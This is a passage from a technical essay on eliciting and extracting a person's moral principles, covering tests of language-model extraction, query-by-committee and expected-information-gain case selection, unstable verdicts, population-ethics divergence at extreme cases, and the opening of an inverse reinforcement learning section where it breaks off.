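Models 1 and 2 look the same on the original verdicts but differ when we reverse them. Model 1 adapts to the reversed verdicts, recovers nearly all of the planted principles, and rarely returns the same top principle when the verdicts are shuffled. Its list of principles therefore probably reflects the person's verdicts, even though it adds only two points to the baseline. Model 2 scores 30% on the reversed verdicts, close to the 22% it would get with no principles, and returns almost the same top principle whatever the verdicts are, so its 80% fit to the original verdicts comes mostly from its default values.

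Model 3's list is clearly informative, because it raises the fit from 55% to 82%. But its top principle appears in 16 of the 20 shuffled runs, and the other principles on the list may account for the whole improvement. To check, one can remove the top principle and measure the fit again. If the fit stays at 82%, nothing in the verdicts supports keeping the top principle.

### When an informed prior helps

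A language model's preferences may help when there are only four verdicts, because a model trained on a great deal of human moral argument could choose among the fitting principles better than chance. A rule such as "lie only on Tuesdays" deserves a low prior, and rejecting it shouldn't require a hundred verdicts.

Good evidence for this comes from outside ethics. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) used GPT-5-Thinking to propose short programs that might explain labelled strings of digits, and kept those that fitted. In one comparison, this method found two of three hidden rules from 100 or fewer examples and all three from 200. On one of the tasks, a small network trained in the usual way fitted nearly all its training examples but scored about 50% on new strings.

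The earlier bound on the number of verdicts can show how much a prior is worth. Suppose we assign each rule a prior *P* before seeing any verdicts, with the priors adding up to one. If a rule reproduces *m* error-free verdicts on randomly drawn cases, we can be 95% confident that it is right about at least 95% of such cases when

*m* ≥ [ln(1/*P*) + ln(20)] / 0.05.

With equal priors on the 243 rules, this takes about 170 verdicts, as before. A rule with a prior of 20% needs about 92, but a rule with a prior of one in 10,000 needs about 244. An informed prior therefore reduces the number of verdicts needed from people whose values resemble the model's and increases it for everyone else.

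The formula only works if the priors are fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts. Someone who raises a rule's prior after seeing that it fits is counting the same evidence twice. When a language model extracts the principles, declaring the prior means publishing the model's version and prompts, the verdicts it gives when it has no principles to work from, and the principles it returns when the verdicts are shuffled. Readers can then see which conclusions would change if they started from different values.

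Another option is to get more of the prior from the person. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes learning principles from people's written reasons as well as their choices, so that the extractor has less to infer. This should help when people know why they judged as they did, but they may not know or may not want to admit it. In Bao and colleagues' study, the attention that reviewers' comments gave to different considerations correlated at 0.49 with the ideals the model listed before seeing any data. For the considerations that gained most after the model saw the scores, the correlation was −0.14. Adding the reviewers' comments to that extraction might therefore have pulled it back towards the model's defaults.

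## Choosing new cases that separate the rivals

An extraction that passes these checks may still leave several principle sets that fit equally well. More verdicts can break the tie only if they concern a *discriminating case*, one on which the rivals disagree. A, B and C all forbid breaking a promise to a friend out of laziness, so a verdict on that case gives no reason to prefer any of them. People will answer only a limited number of questions, which makes the choice of cases important.

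### Asking where the rivals disagree

The simplest rule is to apply every rival to a pool of possible cases and ask the person about the case that divides the rivals most evenly. Computer scientists call this *query by committee*, because the rivals vote on each case like members of a committee. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) credits the method to a 1992 paper by H. S. Seung and others. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) points out that, with two possible verdicts, disagreement is greatest when half the committee votes each way. Either answer to such a case rules out half the rivals, if the person makes no errors.

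The 15 "and" rules that fit the original four verdicts show how much this can save. Each rule requires one or more of four conditions (a life at stake, more good than harm, acceptance, no money motive). The rules split 3 to 12 on the lie to the stranger, but 7 to 8 on any case where exactly one condition fails. The surprise party is one such case, since only the life-at-stake condition fails.

Four such cases, each missing a different condition, are enough to identify the person's rule, because she forbids the act exactly when her rule requires the missing condition. Three cases are too few, since three verdicts can distinguish at most eight of the 15 rules. The earlier bound for randomly drawn cases is about 114 verdicts to choose safely among the 15, though that is a worst-case guarantee.

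This advantage can grow as we demand more accuracy. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020) reports that, under certain conditions, query by committee can reach an error rate of *ε* with a number of questions proportional to log(1/*ε*). With random cases, the number is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% would then take ten times as many random verdicts but only twice as many chosen ones. A wrong answer can eliminate a good hypothesis, as the same paper warns, so we need a rule that allows for errors.

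### Expected information gain

We can give each principle set a probability, instead of counting votes, and calculate how much a verdict should reduce our uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is 0 when one possibility is certain, 1 for two equally probable possibilities and about 1.58 for three.

Write *θ* for the set behind the person's verdicts and *y* for her verdict on case *x*. The *expected information gain* of asking about *x* has two equivalent forms, both of which Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use in *BED-LLM*:

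EIG(*x*) = *H*(*θ*) − E[*H*(*θ* | *y*, *x*)]

EIG(*x*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) − E[*H*(*y* | *θ*, *x*)]

Here E means the average over whatever we don't yet know. The first form is the average drop in uncertainty about the principle sets. The second, usually easier to calculate, is our uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which set she follows.

Suppose A, B and C are equally probable. All three forbid breaking the promise out of laziness, so asking about that case yields 0 bits of information. A permits the lie to the stranger, while B and C forbid it. If the person makes no errors, the probability that she answers "permitted" is 1/3, so her answer has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Knowing her principles would remove all of that uncertainty, so asking about the lie yields 0.92 bits of information about them.

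If 10% of her verdicts are wrong, the probability of "permitted" is

(1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 36.7%,

which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Even if we knew her principles, her errors would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The gain is therefore only about 0.48 bits, roughly half of what it was without errors.

Now suppose she answers "forbidden". By Bayes' theorem, A falls from 33% to 5%, while B and C rise to 47% each. ("Permitted" would have raised A to 82% and left B and C with 9% each.) The answer also changes which case is worth asking about next:

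| Case | A | B | C | Gain at the start | Gain after "forbidden" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie to the stranger | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | 0.48 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Lie about the surprise party | permitted | forbidden | permitted | 0.48 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Lie to the would-be killer | permitted | permitted | forbidden | 0.48 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Break a promise out of laziness | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 0 bits | 0 bits |

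Asking about the stranger again would mostly confirm what we know. The figure of 0.12 bits assumes that her second answer is independent of her first. The party case and the would-be killer case both separate B from C. If we ask about the party and she permits the lie, the probability of C rises to 82%, and A and B end at 9% each.

The subtraction in the second formula matters most for confusing cases. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game about a famous man. The answers to "Is he European?" and "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" are both very uncertain, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits. But the answer about metal would be nearly as uncertain if we knew who he was, so that question gains only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.80 for the first. A moral case can be uninformative in the same way if the person would more or less guess at an answer whichever principles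 she held.

These calculations assume we know what each set of principles implies about the case, which depends on the reader model. A language model that reads a whole list often gives a different verdict from a majority vote of the list's principles, and Clifford and colleagues found that refining the principles raised agreement between the two methods only to 78%. Before asking anyone about a case, it is worth checking that the rival sets disagree under both methods.

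### Experiments built to tell models apart

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1967, George Box and William Hill proposed running next whichever experiment should most reduce the entropy of the probabilities assigned to rival models. They maximised an upper bound on the reduction, which was easier to compute. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) traces related work to 1965, when Hunter and Reiner considered pairs of models in which one is a special case of the other.

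Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov removed that restriction in 1975 with a criterion called T-optimality. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) explains that they treated one model as true and looked for the experiment in which the other would fit worst, even with its free parameters set to fit as well as possible.

Moral principles have adjustable parts too. As in Duhem's argument, a defender of A can keep A despite a "forbidden" verdict on the stranger by revising the estimate of harm. If the new estimate is defensible, the case doesn't separate A from B. By the logic of T-optimality, we should look for a case on which A and B disagree under every reasonable estimate of harm, perhaps by raising the number of people spared the illness from a thousand to a million.

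But the best experiment depends on which models we compare. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) notes that critics often object to optimal designs because researchers must choose model assumptions before they have any data. The objection applies to the four cases that identify an "and" rule. If we join the same conditions with "or" instead, 14 of the 15 fitting rules permit each of those cases. The most informative cases for "or" rules are those in which exactly one condition holds.

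Moral philosophers usually separate theories with pairs of cases. In 1967, Philippa Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards one person instead of five, with a judge who can frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Many people permit steering the tram but forbid framing the man. A principle that counts only deaths can't reproduce both verdicts, because each act sacrifices one person to save five. Judith Jarvis Thomson later made the cases more alike by using a runaway trolley in both and changing how the one person dies. If two cases differ in a single respect and the verdict changes, that respect probably matters.

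A feature that matters in one case may not matter in another. Shelly Kagan argues in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that the weight of one feature can depend on the others (discussed in Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, 2024). For example, whether the person wronged accepts the act might matter when the agent is after money but not when a life is at stake. So it is best to repeat a comparison in several settings before concluding that a feature does or doesn't matter.

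### Language models that choose the questions

Choudhury and colleagues use a language model to propose hypotheses, discard those that conflict with the answers so far, write several candidate questions, and estimate how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. A program then computes each question's expected information gain and selects the question with the highest value to ask next.

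They tested this on the game of 20 Questions with six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories. The success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model simply wrote what it thought was an informative question. These are GPT-4o's results for celebrities:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote an informative question when asked to | 45% |
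| Picked the most informative of several candidates by its own judgment | 50% |
| Picked the question that split the hypotheses most evenly | 63% |
| Picked the question with the highest calculated gain | 86% |

Asking a language model for the case that would best separate A from B isn't enough. The result here came mostly from the calculation.

Learning someone's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions seems closer to learning moral principles, and the improvement on that task was smaller. In both experiments another language model or another copy of the same one gave the answers, so neither shows how well the method works on people.

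In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing questions, partly on real human answers. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on other people's answers to political surveys or mathematics tests. In each of 10,000 trials, the model could choose from 20 questions to ask a new person and then had to predict that person's answers to five others. Choosing by expected information gain always did better than choosing at random, and planning several questions ahead did better still. The relative gain was largest for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave. This is encouraging for ethics, where a prior based on common opinion is least reliable for people with unusual views.

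A related method can produce moral cases in bulk. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict and compared how different language models responded. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The committee consisted of language models rather than principle sets, and the aim was to find flaws in the documents that specify how models should behave. Still, a shortage of cases that separate rival principles is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

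Calculating the gain for every candidate takes many calls to a language model. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) avoids this by training a model in advance to imitate the questions of an agent that does the calculation. The skill didn't transfer to tasks left out of the training, so a model trained to ask about films would need testing on moral cases.

None of these studies asked people about adaptively chosen moral cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues did study moral preferences, such as which patient should get a kidney, but they used simulated people, who behaved in some of the awkward ways that psychologists have observed. Each simulated person made up to 50 choices between two options. As long as preferences stayed fixed, adaptive questions gave more accurate predictions than random ones. But adaptive questions are chosen using earlier answers, and those answers no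 longer applied once preferences changed. When the change came after 20 or 30 choices and each option had ten features, adaptive questions were often no better than random ones and sometimes worse.

Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when the simulated people used information the method didn't have, or when the weights they gave to features varied from one choice to the next. A simple precaution is to begin with practice cases, mix random cases in with the chosen ones, and repeat a few early cases at the end. If the answers to the repeated cases have changed, the early verdicts should count for less.

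### Strange cases and unstable verdicts

The cases that best separate the rivals are often hard for people to judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, where a person barely prefers one option, because these are the most ambiguous. People also contradict themselves most on these cases.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs of patients and at most 1% on uncontroversial ones. The paper also cites an earlier study of trolley-type dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues,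 2025), 404 people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

Searching for maximum disagreement can also produce cases that make no sense. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and adjusted an image until one neural network confidently classified it as a 7 and another as a 3. For many pairs of networks, the resulting image meant nothing to human viewers, so their answers counted against both networks. A program that searches for moral cases may similarly combine features such as an immortal stranger, a lie and a billion headaches into a case that people can't make sense of. One network matched human judgments better than the others did, and it still did so when the search started from real handwritten digits. So it seems sensible to start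 from a real moral case and change as little as possible.

Another remedy is to use a separate error rate for each case. Suppose an ordinary case and a strange one both separate A from B and C, and the three sets are equally probable. If people err 5% of the time on the ordinary case and 20% on the strange one, the expected information gains are 0.65 and 0.25 bits. Asking about the same case on different days gives an estimate of its error rate. As with the reader model, taking the majority of three answers also reduces error if the errors are independent, from 10% to about 3%, for example.

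### Wording and the choice of author

Changing a few words in a case can change its facts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's moral ratings of slightly altered sentences with a language model's. Negative ratings mean that an act is wrong. When "executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops" became "laid off a squad", people's average rating rose from −2.49 to 0.04, but the model's rose only from −4 to −3.61. In some other pairs, the model's rating moved as much as people's or more. A language model used to write or check paraphrases may therefore miss a change that matters to people, and its answers are a poor substitute for theirs.

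It is safer to write several versions of each case, have a person confirm that the facts are the same, and give different versions to different people. If the verdicts depend on the version, the case shouldn't be used to decide between principle sets. Boerstler and colleagues also varied the order of the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left. The reader model needs a similar test. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a test that places irrelevant text before a dilemma to see whether the model's choice changes.

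Whoever writes the cases also limits what those cases can test. The 300,000 scenarios in the stress test came from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations with users, which could easily omit a consideration that Claude rarely raises. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident in a few hypotheses, so they asked for varied batches and removed duplicates. For moral cases, one could also use several language models, collect dilemmas from people, and write cases for every combination of features, such as the 32 kinds in the example. If cases from one author favour A and cases from another favour B, the source is affecting the result.

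### Rivals that nobody has proposed

A verdict can only help us choose among the principle sets we have listed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the general difficulty the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. He adds a historical argument to Duhem's version of this worry: scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted, so present-day scientists are probably in the same position. There is no obvious reason to expect moral philosophers, or language models trained on their work, to do better.

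Sometimes the verdicts show that the list of rules is missing the right one. Suppose we are considering only "and" rules, but the person, as in the earlier example, permits an act if a life is at stake *or* the person wronged would accept it. She permits all four of the cases in which a single condition fails, because at least one of her two conditions still holds in each. Every "and" rule on the list forbids at least one of those cases, so no rule on the list fits her verdicts.

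Errors make the signal less clear, but we can reserve some probability for "none of these". For example, we could give A, B and C 30% each and the remaining 10% to an unknown set that is equally likely to permit or forbid any act, and assume that 10% of verdicts are wrong. If the best of the three matches nine out of ten new verdicts, the probability of the unknown set falls below 1%. If none of them matches more than six, it rises to at least 67%, and we should look for new principles instead of picking the least bad of the three. This method can't detect an unknown rival that agrees with the leading set on every case we ask about, which is another reason to include some random cases.

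People's comments can suggest considerations that the principle sets leave out. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining a choice, and others said they needed more information. So it helps to let people answer "it depends" and say what it depends on. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) goes further by having a language model question people in an open-ended conversation. A consideration that nobody had listed can then be included in a new principle set, which is added to the rivals if it fits the verdicts collected so far.

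### When to stop asking

We don't need to identify the person's principles completely if the remaining rivals agree wherever we plan to use them. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the *region of disagreement* as the set of cases on which at least two remaining rivals differ. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) measures disagreement as a probability over a distribution of cases, so common kinds of cases count more than rare ones. For an AI system, that distribution should come from the requests it will receive.

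The region gives an unlikely rival as much influence as a likely one. To take the probabilities into account, let *w*(*x*) be the weight of case *x*, with the weights adding up to one. Add up the probabilities of the sets that permit the act and of those that forbid it, and call the smaller total *m*(*x*). The remaining disagreement is

*R* = Σ *w*(*x*) × *m*(*x*).

If one of the listed sets is right, *R* is the chance that the more probable verdict on a case in use differs from that set's verdict.

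Suppose that A, B and C agree on 900 of 1,000 cases sampled from use. Of the other 100, A alone dissents on 40, B alone on 50 and C alone on 10. If the three sets are equally probable, *R* is 3.3%. The verdicts on the stranger and the party raise C's probability to 82% and lower the others' to 9% each, which reduces *R* to 1.0%. Anyone who had decided in advance to stop once *R* fell below 2% could stop there, even though the sets still disagree on 10% of the cases.

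Cases with more at stake should get more weight, because an average can hide a few disagreements about life and death. The sample also has to be large enough. If two sets of principles agree on all 300 randomly sampled cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1% of such cases.

Stopping also makes sense if *R* is still too high but no available case is expected to yield more than, say, 0.05 bits. This happens when people's verdicts on the remaining cases are too unstable, and it always happens with rivals such as A and A\*, which no case can separate. The result should then include all the surviving sets and the cases on which they disagree. A low *R* applies only to the kinds of case in the sample, so it gives no assurance about situations nobody has encountered yet.

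## How fitted principles diverge on extreme and unprecedented cases

Two sets of principles can agree on nearly every familiar case because the features they rely on usually occur together. In ordinary life, most lies that do more harm than good are ones the person deceived would object to, so A and C forbid many of the same lies. They disagree about the lie to the stranger because it does a great deal of good but he would still object to it. The clearest example comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people.

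### Total and average welfare

Suppose a number measures how well each person's life goes, and zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One principle ranks outcomes by total welfare, the sum of these numbers. Another ranks them by average welfare. For *n* people,

total = *n* × average.

If two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with higher average welfare also has higher total welfare. Average and total utilitarianism therefore agree on every such comparison, so no number of verdicts on these cases can distinguish between them.

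In these comparisons, nobody else ever exists. (The average would otherwise depend on how well everybody else lives.)

| First outcome | Second outcome | Higher total | Higher average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people at 80 | 100 people at 70 | First (8,000 against 7,000) | First |
| 100 people at 80 | 200 people at 50 | Second (10,000 against 8,000) | First |
| 100 people at 80 | 1,000,000 people at 1 | Second (1,000,000 against 8,000) | First |

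In the last row, the second outcome has 125 times the total welfare and the first has 80 times the average.

Infinitely many other principles also fit the fixed-number verdicts. For example, we could rank outcomes by

average × *n*^*α*,

where *α* = 0 gives the average, *α* = 1 gives the total, and anything in between is a compromise. In the last row, the outcomes tie when *α* is about 0.48. Someone who judges the hundred people better rules out every larger *α*, including the total, but every smaller one still fits.

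### Correlated measures at the extremes

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) discusses a general statistical version of this divergence, which appears at the tails, or far ends, of a distribution. Height helps in basketball and serving speed helps in tennis, but the tallest basketball players aren't the best and the fastest servers don't win the most.

Lewis explains this with an imaginary society where wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The 10 are probably near average in conscientiousness, because there are so few of them. Some of the 500 are probably two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than a typical member of the 10.

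How often does the top case on one measure also come top on the other? Suppose both measures follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. A case comes top on both if each of the other *n* − 1 cases scores lower on both. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a random case scores below *x* on the first measure and below *y* on the second, the chance of a shared top case is

*n* × E[*F*(*X*, *Y*)^(*n* − 1)],

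a formula given by Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*.

| Number of cases | Chance that one case is top on both measures |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 86% |
| about 70 | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 37% |
| 1,000,000 | about 20% |

The first figure comes from an exact formula for two cases, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, and the second from simulations, both in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last two come from integrating the formula above numerically. The same essay exaggerates in describing a shared top case among a million as nearly impossible even at a correlation of 0.95, since the chance is about one in five at 0.9 and higher at 0.95. For any correlation below 1, the chance does approach zero as the number of cases grows.

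Not all correlated measures behave like this. Dombry and colleagues study records at different weather stations, where the chance of a shared maximum at two stations can level off above zero because one large storm may cause the heaviest rainfall at both. So a high correlation between two principles' scores on ordinary cases isn't enough to predict how the scores will compare at the extremes. That depends on whether the thing that makes a case extreme affects both scores.

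### From strength and happiness to morality

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, applied Lewis's idea to concepts and then to ethics. His first example is happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a healthy millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those examples don't determine whether it refers to satisfaction or to positive emotion. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness without noticing that they mean different things, and then disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

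Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under utilitarian, religious and rule-based systems, and a system seems plausible partly because it fits such cases. But he doubts that correlated measures, such as arm and grip strength, are the right comparison. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the best possible world by one moral system's standards may be an abomination by another's. He instead compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, several of which share the same track for many stops and then go to opposite ends of the region.

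The arithmetic of total and average welfare supports his doubt. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.9, a case four standard deviations above average on one should be about 3.6 above on the other, so the best case on one is usually very good on the other. But the million people at welfare 1 have the highest total in the table and the lowest average. The relationship between the measures has changed in this case, since drawing more cases from the same source wouldn't usually produce such a complete reversal.

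To see how, take logarithms, assuming that average welfare is positive: log total = log *n* + log average. If population size and average welfare vary independently, the correlation between log total and log average is

*σ*_a / √(*σ*_a² + *σ*_n²),

where *σ*_a and *σ*_n are the standard deviations of log average and log *n*. The correlation is 1 if the number of people never changes and 0.9 if *σ*_n is about half of *σ*_a. It drops to 0.45 if *σ*_n is twice *σ*_a.

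It can even become negative if larger populations are worse off. If we add an outcome with 10,000 people at welfare 9, for a total of 90,000, the million people come first by total welfare, followed by the 10,000 and then the 100. The order by average welfare is the reverse.

### Very small chances of saving many lives

Principles for choosing under uncertainty diverge in a similar way. Here are three ways to value a chance of saving lives:

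- **Expected number:** Multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them.
- **Threshold:** Do the same, but ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a billion.
- **Bounded value:** Count saving *v* lives as worth *v* / (1 + *v*/10⁹), which never reaches a billion, and multiply that by the probability.

| Choice | Expected number | Threshold | Bounded value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
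| 90% chance of saving 100 people, or save 50 for certain | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| One-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people, or save 1,000 for certain | gamble | certainty | certainty |
| 50% chance of saving a trillion people, or save ten billion for certain | gamble | gamble | certainty |

In the second row, the gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the certain rescue. Under the threshold principle it has no value, and under the bounded principle it is worth less than saving one life. Judgments about ambulances or vaccines would hardly ever distinguish between the three principles, because those cases rarely involve probabilities that small or numbers that large.

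All three principles have implications that are hard to accept. The first can require us to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. The threshold principle lets us ignore each of 10,000 separate one-in-ten-billion risks, but not the single one-in-a-million risk they add up to, so the answer depends on how we group them. The bounded principle requires us to choose a chance of saving ten billion people over half that chance of saving a trillion.

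It is hard to find a principle that avoids implausible verdicts in every extreme case. Suppose you can trade the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 90% chance of saving 10,000. Many people would accept, and a second trade that again multiplies the number by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth looks about as good. After 263 such trades, the probability is below one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every trade has to prefer that final gamble to the certain rescue, unless they deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have developed a puzzle of this form.

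### Treating extreme cases as tests

One reason to ask about extreme cases is that familiar ones, such as fixed-number comparisons, may not separate the rival principles at all. Even if a person errs at random 30% of the time about the case of the million people, her verdict still provides about 0.12 bits of information for distinguishing between two equally probable principles.

But errors about such cases may not be random, because people find it hard to imagine a million lives. Someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare will still favour the hundred people if she responds to the million as though they were fewer than 8,000. Suppose 95% of those who follow the average principle favour the hundred, and 70% of those who follow the total principle do too because of this mistake. A verdict for the hundred then raises the probability of the average principle only from 50% to 58%. If just 5%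 of those who follow the total principle made the mistake, the probability would rise to 95%.

A milder case may be a better test because it is easier to imagine. For example, total and average utilitarianism give opposite rankings of a population of 100 people at welfare level 80 and one of 200 people at level 50.

Suppose someone judges the 200 people better in that comparison but also judges the hundred better than the million. This combination seems natural, but it rules out the total, the average and every compromise between them, because the first judgment requires an *α* above 0.68 and the second an *α* below 0.48.

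Critical-level utilitarianism fits both verdicts, as well as every fixed-number verdict. It subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the amount is 5, the hundred people score 7,500, the 200 score 9,000 and the million score −4,000,000. But adding one person at −80 changes the score by −85, while adding a hundred people at 3 changes it by −200. The principle therefore implies that it is better to create one miserable person than a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Testing principles against extreme verdicts has eliminated two of them here, but the one that remains has an implication that many people would find at least as bad.

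### Limiting principles to familiar cases

We could instead refuse to apply a principle beyond the evidence for it. One reader of Alexander's essay commented that every morality depends on the world it developed in, so anyone who proposes one should describe the worlds in which it works. The reader also declines to answer thought experiments where both options are repugnant.

For the population example, the limited principle would be "if two outcomes contain the same number of people, choose the one with more welfare". It fits all the fixed-number verdicts and implies nothing about the million. This seems the most accurate statement of what those verdicts support. Unlike Goodman-style principles, which switch from one rule to another at an arbitrary point, it gives no rule for cases where the numbers differ.

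The main difficulty is that some decisions fall outside the range of cases the principles were fitted to. A government whose policies affect how many children people have will influence the size of its population, whether or not it has a principle for choosing that size.

It is also hard to say where the range ends. Under one definition, a case is familiar only if each of its features falls within the middle 95% of what people have judged before. If the features are independent, 77% of ordinary cases with five features qualify, but only 36% of those with twenty. A looser definition would include cases whose features are familiar separately but have never occurred together.

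Another commenter proposes a cautious rule for unfamiliar cases, which is to scale the rival principles so that they roughly agree in ordinary life, then choose the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. The choice depends on what we count as ordinary. Suppose the options are a hundred people with welfare 80 each and a million people with welfare 1 each. If we scale the total and average principles to agree for populations of 100, the hundred score 80 on both, while the million score 10,000 on the total and 1 on the average, so the rule selects the hundred. If we scale them to agree for populations of a million, the million score 1 on both, while the hundred score 0.008 on the total and 80 on the average, so the rule selects the million.

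### Accepting the surprising verdict

Some philosophers accept what their best principle implies, even if it seems wrong. In population ethics, much of the argument concerns what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare implies this conclusion. If ten billion people each have a welfare level of 80, a population of more than 800 billion people at level 1 has a higher total and so ranks as better.

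*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 others, 2021) argues that implying the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to show that a theory is inadequate, and that the theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. One can agree with this without believing the Repugnant Conclusion, because the claim is only that a theory doesn't have to avoid it.

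Accepting the total principle's surprising verdicts removes an objection to it, but doesn't give us a reason to prefer it to the average principle, whose defenders can also accept surprising verdicts. Suppose 100 people live in misery, each at a welfare level of −80. Adding 100 more at −70 raises the average to −75, so the average principle counts the addition as an improvement. If both sides are equally willing to accept such results, neither principle has an advantage. Accepting a surprising verdict makes sense only if we already have some reason, besides the familiar cases, to favour the principle behind it.

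### Describing a person's values or finding the right ones

The best response depends partly on what the principles are for. Alexander describes himself as an ethical subjectivist, meaning he thinks morality depends on people's moral ideas. He worries that any rule, taken far enough, will conflict with much of what we mean by morality. He thinks someone who believes in moral facts independent of our ideas has less reason to worry, because the true principle may simply be surprising.

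Alexander also says he finds the extreme consequences of both rival principles repugnant. One reader objected that if Alexander had no definite moral system, he ought to be indifferent between them, so the repugnance must have some source. Another replied that a strong reaction isn't a considered judgment. A person may be horrified by both outcomes and still not know, even after careful thought, which is worse.

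If her reaction comes from a definite rule, her rejections of the million and of the extra miserable people are both evidence about that rule, and we should look for principles that fit both. If she has no considered judgment about such cases, recording "better" or "worse" would attribute to her a verdict she never gave. It is safer to let her say she doesn't know, and to ask her again after she has heard the arguments on each side.

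### Checking a principle outside its range

The extraction studies described earlier mostly tested principles on verdicts from the same source as those used to extract them. A stricter test would rank the verdicts by how extreme the cases are, for example by the number of people affected, extract principles from the least extreme 80%, and measure their fit to the other 20%. If fit falls much more than it does when a random 20% is held out, the principles probably shouldn't be used on even more extreme cases.

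Even this test needs some variation in the feature that matters. If every verdict compares populations of equal size, the total and average principles will both pass. We can still vary population size ourselves to find where they begin to disagree. When we compare 100 people at 80 with a larger group at 70, both principles favor the smaller group until the larger one reaches 115 people, at which point the total principle favors the larger group. If that number were published alongside the principle, users would know how large the second group could get before the choice between total and average affected the answer.

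## What choices can never reveal about the values behind them

Even if we could watch everything a person ever did, more than one account of her values would still fit her behaviour. Researchers have proved this in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. One project in the field estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that in each, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

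### Rewards and policies

At each moment the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each possible next state. A *reward function* R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called *discounting*. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal policies are those with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

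Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a policy, reversing the usual task of finding a good policy for a given reward function. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, they observed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when no step earns anything.

We can exclude this answer if we know that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An action it never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take. In the moral case, a person can give us this information directly by telling us that an act is forbidden. Even with this information, many reward functions remain possible.

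### An example with three states

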